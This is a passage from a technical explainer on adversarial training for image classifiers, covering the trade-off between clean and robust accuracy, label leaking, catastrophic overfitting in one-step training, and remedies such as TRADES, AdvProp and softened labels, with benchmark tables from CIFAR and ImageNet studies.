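In the fixed set, the feature's mean stays at −0.2y whatever the new classifier does, so a negative weight improves its predictions and it learns the feature backwards. When the program recomputes the attack, a negative weight makes the attacker push the feature's mean the other way, to 0.6y. The classifier then does even worse than with a positive weight, and only a weight of zero keeps the feature from hurting it.

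The classifier therefore uses only the strong feature and is right 90% of the time on both clean and attacked data. On clean data, standard training gives 98.8% accuracy, and training on the fixed set with true labels gives 6.7%.

With a smaller budget, the weak features keep some of their value, and the best classifier still uses them, with less weight relative to the strong feature:

| Budget in training and attack | Standard classifier, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean |
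|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.15 | 81.6% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.4 | 6.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by less than one point but raises accuracy under attack by less than two. At budgets of 0.2 and above, it lowers clean accuracy by 8.8 points. The drop doesn't grow with the budget because at 0.2 the classifier already no longer uses any of the weak features.

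### The cost in clean accuracy

Real networks show a similar loss. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for a copy trained normally, but its accuracy under a 100-step targeted attack at 8/255 was 61.6%, compared with 0.7% for the normal copy. Targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones, so accuracy under an untargeted attack would be lower. The clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports a drop from 81.7% to 78.2% for EfficientNet-B3.

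Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the gap for 186 robust models on RobustBench. For about half of them, he found a published accuracy for a standard network with exactly the same architecture:

| Data and budget | Models with an exact match | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
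| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The ℓ2 budget is the weaker of the two used on CIFAR-10, so the first two rows are consistent with the toy problem. The individual gaps vary a lot. One ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its standard counterpart, and another was 20.5 points less accurate.

These comparisons are rough because the standard accuracies come from other papers and model collections, and the training recipes differ. Many of the robust CIFAR networks also trained on extra or synthetic images. If the standard networks had used the same images, the gaps would probably be larger.

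Kurakin and colleagues reported a much smaller drop in accuracy on clean ImageNet images in 2016, from 78.4% to 77.6%. But half of each training batch was clean, and they computed the perturbations in a single step. The network was about as accurate on one-step attacks as on clean images, at 74.5% for perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. An iterated attack towards the least likely class cut its accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% without adversarial training. A small drop in clean accuracy therefore means little unless the network has also been tested with a strong attack.

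### The best current results

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks this way, but Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024, and at least one later result is better.

That result comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, partly on images from a diffusion model. Most of the leaderboard's top networks are WideResNets, convolutional networks named for their depth and width. WRN-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design.

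| Data and budget | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | yes | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ViT-L/2 | yes | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | yes | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |

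ViT-L/2 has about as many parameters as WRN-70-16, and it trained for 10,000 epochs.

In Bunzel's comparison, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse has the highest accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. The robust figure may be too high. A MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but RobustBench lowers this to 73.10% because an attack adapted to the operator fooled it more often.

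Results at this level need a lot of data and computation. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's own images with a multi-step attack reached 82.36% accuracy on clean images and 50.49% against AutoAttack.

The best figures also don't come from training only on adversarial images. Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES, which trains the network to classify the clean image and penalises any difference between its outputs for the clean and perturbed versions. The results of Mądry and colleagues and of Crawford and colleagues are better evidence for networks trained without clean images.

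Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies a quarter of attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. Extrapolating from these measurements, they predict that robust accuracy with current methods would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation.

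Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one class vary in nearly every dimension. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robustness rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. So even the most robust networks confidently put many images in a class where no person would put them.

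### Three explanations of the cost

In the toy problem, the classifier loses accuracy because it gives up weak features that predict the class. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data and the best possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues used their version of this problem to argue that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable.

The size of the loss depends on how good the remaining features are. If the strong feature were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, standard training would give 99.7% and adversarial training 99.0%, a loss of only 0.7 points. The toy problem therefore shows that a loss can be unavoidable, but not that it is for photographs. People recognise photographs well, and as Salvatore and colleagues point out, the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. This suggests that photographs contain robust features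 that are nearly sufficient for classification, at least for objects people recognise easily.

A network might still fail to learn those features from the images it has. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify correctly throughout a region around each training image, but it can do this without classifying correctly in the regions around new images. The clearest comparison of training data on RobustBench comes from a paper in which WRN-70-16 was trained with and without additional photographs. With them, clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

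Synthetic images have a similar effect. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, with different proportions of real and synthetic images, and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

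Clean and robust accuracy rise together almost to the end, which is hard to explain if every gain in robustness must reduce clean accuracy. But vision transformers need a lot of data even in standard training, so some of the rise from 77% to 94% may be unrelated to adversarial examples. The experiment did not include standard networks trained on the same mixtures for comparison.

Limited capacity could also lower accuracy on clean images, since a boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks assigned every image to one class after PGD training, although they classified well when trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of their narrow network on clean images by 13.3 points (from 92.7% to 79.4%) and that of a network ten times wider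 by 7.9 points.

RobustBench makes it possible to separate size from data to some extent. These CIFAR-10 figures come from two papers of 2021, one for each column, and show clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 8/255:

| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 87.35% / 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 87.50% / 63.38% |
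| WRN-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 88.74% / 66.10% |

With 100 million images, going from the smallest network to the largest adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Beyond a certain size, extra capacity seems to improve mainly robustness. A WRN-70-16 from 2023 was trained on half as many synthetic images, made with a better diffusion model, and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Image quality probably mattered more than quantity, though the training methods also differed.

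Pan and Yao caution that with hundreds of millions of generated images, training and test data may no longer be clearly separate, which could make robustness look better than it is. This would affect the newest results most.

Part of the drop in clean accuracy may also come from settings that weight robustness too heavily. In TRADES, the parameter β controls this weight. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

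On CIFAR-10, a shortage of useful training data explains a large part of the usual loss in clean accuracy, and small networks lose more. CIFAR-100 fits this explanation, since it has a tenth as many photographs per class and nearly twice the loss. The rest may come from giving up non-robust features. The loss's dependence on the perturbation budget supports this, as does the fact that networks can learn to classify clean images from such features alone. But these comparisons don't show how large that remainder is. For instance, WRN-70-16 has no published standard accuracy, so Bunzel uses the 95.34% accuracy of a smaller related network. Measured against that figure, its loss shrinks from 10 points without extra data to 2 points with 50 million synthetic images, but a standard WRN-70-16 trained on the same images might well score higher than 95.34%.

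### How a one-step attack can miss

PGD makes adversarial training slow. In Pan and Yao's comparison, training a ResNet-18 took 116 minutes with PGD and 33 minutes with FGSM, which is a strong reason to use FGSM's single step. But the network can learn a function that curves in a way that makes a single step ineffective.

Suppose one pixel value, u, is 0 in every clean image, and a network computes its score for y = +1 against y = −1 as

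h(u) = u − 10u³.

The attacker may change u by 0.4. At u = 0 the slope is 1, so to lower the score of an image with y = +1, FGSM moves u down to −0.4. This instead raises the score from 0 to −0.4 + 0.64 = 0.24, so the network classifies the image correctly. For y = −1, FGSM moves u up to 0.4 and the score is −0.24, which is also correct. The network is therefore right on 100% of FGSM images. On clean images the score is always 0, so the network can only guess and is right 50% of the time.

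An iterated attack with steps of 0.1, by contrast, reduces the network's accuracy to 0%. It moves u to −0.1, where the score is −0.09, and then to −0.2, where it is −0.12. The slope has the opposite sign at −0.2, so the attack alternates between these two values, and the network is wrong at both.

Real networks can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking. They can also suddenly lose their resistance to iterated attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

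### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking on ImageNet when they trained and tested a network with FGSM. They compared it with a network trained and tested on a one-step attack towards the class the network considers least likely, which doesn't use the true label:

| Attack in training and test | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
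| One step to the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues believe that its single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network learns to recognise the change and read the label from it. Iterated attacks don't have this effect, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Wen and colleagues trained a network only on FGSM versions of photographs, and it did far better on attacked images than on clean ones. This may be a more extreme case of the same effect.

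Label leaking is easy to overlook when the attack also causes many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network leaked labels on 79 of 10,000 test images, but nobody noticed at first because its error rate was still higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

One can check for label leaking by repeating the test with an attack that doesn't use the true label. An image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is also a warning sign, because a working attack should never raise accuracy.

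For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend generating adversarial images with the network's own prediction in place of the true label. In their comparison, training on such images gave only 40.9% accuracy on FGSM images at a budget of 8, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. Training on images perturbed towards a random class or the least likely one gave about 76% and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point, but neither choice protects against iterated attacks.

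Mądry and colleagues saw the same problem on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Networks trained on FGSM images did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train with in those cases.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on one-step attacks often become robust to PGD for a while, then lose that robustness within about an epoch. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly, and notes that this is most common with one-step attacks but not limited to them.

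Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and three different random seeds. Every run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy on validation images under 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Checkpoints taken 100 batches apart, about a quarter of an epoch, show what changed:

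| | Last checkpoint before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10 steps of PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row explains the others. Once the FGSM perturbation has nothing in common with the one PGD finds, it no longer harms the network, so the network is in effect training on clean images and its clean accuracy rises. Unusually high clean accuracy is therefore a reason for suspicion when judging a low-compute method of adversarial training.

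About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images the network had classified by a narrow margin from the start. In a second run with a different seed, the images failed in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

Pan also investigated why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. He started from a running average of the network's parameters, which was still robust, and moved in a straight line to the collapsed parameters, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss has almost no slope along this line, gradient descent does little to move the parameters back toward the robust average.

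According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), the collapse is like a backdoor because the network overfits to the one-step perturbation as it would to a trigger planted in the data. This resembles label leaking. It is also compatible with Pan's account, which describes how the parameters move, while the backdoor account describes what the network has learned.

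### Warning signs and checks

Training loss and accuracy under FGSM do not reveal the collapse, because both look normal or even improve while it happens. Accuracy under a PGD attack with few steps can be just as misleading. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3 PGD steps of size 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under 10 steps collapsed.

The earliest sign Pan found was a fall in the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss it.

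A simpler precaution is to run at least 10 steps of PGD on held-out images after every epoch and keep the parameters with the highest accuracy under this attack. Pan and Yao do this for every method they compare, which is probably why plain FGSM training has an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28% in their results instead of nearly zero.

Even a 10-step PGD attack can miss a network's lack of robustness. Pan and Yao trained three networks with ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear. Under 10-step PGD, the networks' accuracy averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so none can have scored much below 46%. Under AutoAttack, the average was 32.46% and the standard deviation 25.27 points, most likely because two networks scored about 47% and the third only a few percent. Final evaluations should therefore include AutoAttack and list the result of every run, since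 an average can hide one network's failure.

### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

The oldest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. This can help, as the one-pixel network shows. For an image with y = +1, a single step from about 40% of random starts reaches a point where the network is wrong. Training then penalises the bend in the score, which plain FGSM misses.

Pan and Yao tested this and many later remedies on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, training schedule and data. Some of their averages over three runs are:

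| Method | What it changes | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nothing | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | Starts from a random point | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 |
| Free-AT | Repeats each batch and reuses its gradients | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | Uses stronger random noise | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | Penalises gradients that differ between nearby points | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 |
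| FGSM-PGI | Starts from perturbations saved earlier in training | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 |
| LIET | Removes label information during training | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 |
| PGD with averaged parameters | Uses several steps | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 |

N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbation back to the budget, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains. A random start alone isn't reliable, since FGSM-RS's AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD's robust accuracy and take well under half the time, but their clean accuracy is roughly two points lower.

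Pan's own remedy changes the parameters instead of the attack. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy on held-out images attacked with 10 steps of PGD. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program resets the parameters to their running average, which changes slowly and so hasn't yet lost that accuracy. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. AutoAttack accuracy with resets averaged 50.45%, practically the same as for PGD with averaged parameters.

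The reset works only if the average stays robust. Pan reports that it fails for plain FGSM training, where the parameters keep drifting in one direction and eventually shift the average too.

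## Recovering accuracy on clean images

The right remedy for poor clean accuracy depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the network. If not, a remedy is worthwhile only if it makes the network more accurate on clean images than standard training would, since standard training takes the least compute. If attacks are likely, a gain in clean accuracy is of little use if robust accuracy falls.

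In the toy problem, trading one kind of accuracy for the other is easy. Consider rules that answer with the sign of S + a · sign(s), where a is the weight on the strong feature and the attack budget is 0.4:

| Weight a | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (best for clean data) | 98.8% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 30 | 91.6% | 75.7% |
| 40 | 90.2% | 88.0% |
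| Strong feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Lowering *a* always recovers clean accuracy, and some remedies for real networks do little more than this. Others improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, which is possible because real networks rarely make the best use of their data.

### Mixing clean and adversarial images

The oldest remedy is to train on both kinds of image at once, with the loss

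α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + δ, y).

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with FGSM perturbations and α = 0.5, which reduced the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted when trained without adversarial images and had an error of 1.14%. Adding adversarial images and a new rule for when to stop training reduced the error to an average of 0.782% over five runs. The error on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training.

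On ImageNet, by contrast, Kurakin and colleagues found that training on mixed batches lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, although clean images carried about 77% of the weight in the loss. A deeper network lost 0.6 points. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as a regulariser, which restricts what a network can fit. This helps when a network overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so restricting them further lowered their clean accuracy.

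Later results partly fit this explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had used changes of up to 16. Accuracy on clean images rose from 84.5% to 85.1% for the large EfficientNet-B7. It fell by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points for ResNet-200, which is also large, so network size alone doesn't decide the outcome.

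Mixed batches are risky for anyone who needs robustness. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weights on clean and adversarial examples, using 10-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 88.06% on clean images and 49.75% under PGD, but only 7.03% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result greatly overstated its robustness.

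### Fine-tuning on clean images

Another option is to train on adversarial images first and on clean ones afterwards. Xie and colleagues did this on ImageNet, with 175 epochs of adversarial training before the switch. EfficientNet-B3's accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than with purely adversarial training, but still 0.2 points below standard training. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8% accuracy, 0.3 points above standard training. The fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the adversarial training that must come first.

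Xie and colleagues focused on clean accuracy and do not report these networks' accuracy under attack. It probably falls, because the clean loss does not measure robustness. In the toy problem, enough fine-tuning on clean data would restore the standard classifier.

Adding a term to the loss can slow this forgetting. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) describes fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 while penalising any difference between its internal features and those of the original network. The paper reports that this preserves the original network's robustness and gives clean accuracy comparable to that of a network built on standard features.

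Training can also start with clean images and introduce adversarial ones later. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) fine-tunes a fully trained standard network on adversarial images, reportedly with a tenth of the usual training time and no loss of accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had less success when they trained on clean images alone for up to 40,000 of about 150,000 steps before mixing in adversarial ones. The delay changed final accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points, and long delays lowered accuracy on images with large perturbations by up to 4 points.

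### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Xie and colleagues worried that fine-tuning might overwrite useful features learned from adversarial images. Their alternative, AdvProp, trains on clean and adversarial images together but normalises them separately.

Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales each internal value v of a network:

v′ = γ · (v − μ) / σ + b.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch during training and from a running average afterwards. The network learns γ and b. Suppose an internal value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A half-and-half batch then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, which are wrong for both kinds of image. Normalising with these figures gives the clean values an average of −0.71 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71 instead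 of 1.

AdvProp avoids this with a second set of normalisation layers:

1. Attack the network with the auxiliary layers switched on.
2. Run the clean batch through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the parameters. All the other layers are shared.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

The extra layers add only about 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7. Most of the added computation comes from the attack, because with five PGD steps each batch needs about seven gradient computations instead of one.

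With AdvProp, ResNet-50 scored 0.4 points above standard training instead of 3.2 below it, and ResNet-200 gained 0.8 points. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2%, only 0.1 points more than with ordinary mixing. Gains were at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. The benefit was much greater on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

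Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch by testing clean images with the auxiliary layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet and by 1.9 for B7, so they concluded that large networks process clean and adversarial images more similarly than small ones do. However, switching layers changes γ and b as well as μ and σ, so the test can't show that the statistics are responsible.

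Zhang and colleagues separated these two parts on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255:

| What is separate | Layers used in the test | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Everything | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| Everything | Adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| γ and b only | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% |
| γ and b only | Adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% |
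| μ and σ only | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% |
| μ and σ only | Adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% |

Using separate γ and b for clean and adversarial images has almost the same effect as separating everything, even though the two kinds of image still share their statistics. Zhang and colleagues also found that these statistics are similar when both kinds of image use the same γ and b. They conclude that the network is learning two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and needs a few separate parameters for each. Their experiments use small images, so they don't directly test why AdvProp helps on ImageNet, but they weaken the mismatch explanation.

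The table also shows that the clean layers, which AdvProp keeps, leave the network with practically no robustness. A user cannot combine the best figures of the two branches without knowing beforehand which images have been attacked. Separating only μ and σ gives a compromise, with 89.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.95% on attacked ones from a single set of layers. It failed at a perturbation budget of 16/255, where AutoAttack accuracy with the clean layers was 0%.

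### Training with a smaller budget

For a network that must resist attack, the simplest adjustment is to lower the budget used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested each version with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
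|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |

Training at 8/255 is a mistake if realistic attacks stay within 2/255, because it lowers clean accuracy by seven points and also makes the network less robust to those attacks. If attacks can reach 8/255, a smaller training budget improves clean accuracy only by reducing robustness.

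Hou and Liu's method gives the network the perturbation budget as an extra input, which rescales and shifts its internal values. One network then covers every budget, with 4.6% more parameters. With the input set to 8/255, it had 87.44% accuracy on clean images and 45.16% under attack at 8/255, both higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Setting the input to zero raised clean accuracy to 93.85% but lowered accuracy under the same attack to 11.68%. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 with the input set to 8/255 had 34.01% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 36.76% for ordinary adversarial training.

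### TRADES

Instead of changing the budget, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the loss. (This is a different team from the one that studied normalisation.) They start from the fact that a network fails under attack either because it already gets the clean image wrong or because it gets it right but a decision boundary lies within the budget:

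robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the form that *SORA* gives, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) over all δ within the budget ].

Here p(x) is the set of class probabilities the network assigns to x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Only the first term uses the label.

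The attack in the second term is PGD, but it maximizes the divergence instead of the usual loss. It has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero. Training takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training with the same number of attack steps.

These are results at different values of β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD in the test:

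| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the value from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robustness by one, so high values are a poor choice for someone who wants better clean accuracy.

On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy to 56.61%. Later comparisons are less favourable to TRADES. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to 79.67% clean accuracy with TRADES and 82.92% with ordinary PGD training, while AutoAttack accuracy differed by less than a point (47.62% and 46.74%). Hou and Liu cite earlier research in which plain adversarial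 training balanced clean and robust accuracy about as well as TRADES once the training budget was adjusted. TRADES is therefore a convenient way to choose a balance between the two, but the evidence that it achieves a better balance than ordinary adversarial training is mixed.

### More training data

As the CIFAR-10 comparisons showed, extra photographs or synthetic images can greatly raise both clean and robust accuracy. The photographs don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard network learns from the labelled images and then labels the unlabelled ones, and a new network trains adversarially on both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this with TRADES. The new network learns to give the standard network's label both for each clean unlabelled image and for an attacked version of it. The standard network makes a sensible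 teacher because it is more accurate on clean images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists extra unlabelled data among the main ways to improve the trade-off itself, rather than raise one kind of accuracy by lowering the other.

The drawbacks are the computing time and the need for suitable images, and no amount of data restores features that an attacker can reverse.

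In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) create attacks with StyleGAN, an image generator. They start from an image it made and adjust its internal settings until the classifier errs. This may change colours, furniture or camera angle, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. They train on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and report better accuracy on clean images, along with resistance to kinds of attack not used in training. But the method needs a good generator for the type of image being classified, and they tested it mainly on faces and on scenes such as bedrooms. It also addresses a broader kind of robustness than resistance to perturbations within a fixed ε.

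### Softer labels and weaker attacks

Two recent methods keep the same images but change what adversarial training demands of the network.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, attribute part of the lost accuracy to features that are hard to learn under attack. Suppose each class has two features, and 60% of its images show both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. A network that has learned the first feature classifies 80% of clean images correctly. In standard training, learning the second feature as well always helps.

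Learning the second feature may reduce the network's overall accuracy under attack. A newly learned feature is fragile because the neurons that detect it still carry the dense mixture of other patterns that Allen-Zhu and Li described. An attacker can exploit that mixture even on images that the network already classified correctly. With example values, Zhou and Pei's formula predicts that learning the second feature lowers the probability of a correct answer under attack from 52% to 21% on images with both features, and raises it from 0% to 20% on images with only the second. Averaged over all images, the loss is about 19 percentage points and the gain about 4, so adversarial training does not favor learning the second feature. Without it, the network also fails on clean images that contain only that feature. Nobody has measured these values in a real network.

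Their remedy guides the robust network with a standard network, which has presumably learned both features. The robust network starts from the standard network's parameters. For each attacked image, it is trained to match a softened version of the standard network's output on the clean original. The softening divides the standard network's scores by a temperature before they are converted into probabilities. With two classes and a temperature of 5, a probability of 99% becomes about 71%. As in TRADES, a further loss term, weighted by β, penalises differences between the robust network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

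Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD were both lower with a temperature of 1 than with 5, so the softening matters. The method adds one standard training run and one pass through the standard network for each batch.

Wang and colleagues studied which training images need a full-strength attack. They identified borderline images, which a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's final robustness, though it did affect clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. Wang and colleagues infer that full-strength attacks on borderline images complicate the decision boundary for no benefit.

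Wang and colleagues therefore use a smaller budget for borderline images. They also add a consistency term. The program makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, then attacks both and blends the results. The network's output on this blend should match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. The method has to attack two copies of each image, and Wang and colleagues say computational efficiency remains a concern.

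The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each compared with the same paper's PGD training, are:

| Method | Clean, before | Clean, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened labels, β = 0 | 83.92% | 86.54% | 43.77% | 50.01% |
| Softened labels, β = 6 | 83.92% | 83.45% | 43.77% | 51.87% |
| Robust Alignment | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |

The first method looks much stronger partly because its baseline is weak. Pan and Yao used ordinary PGD training with averaged parameters and got 82.36% accuracy on clean images and 50.49% against AutoAttack. Compared with that network, softened labels with β = 0 add about four points of clean accuracy but no robustness. That would still be a good result, but the comparison is inexact because the training set-ups differ.

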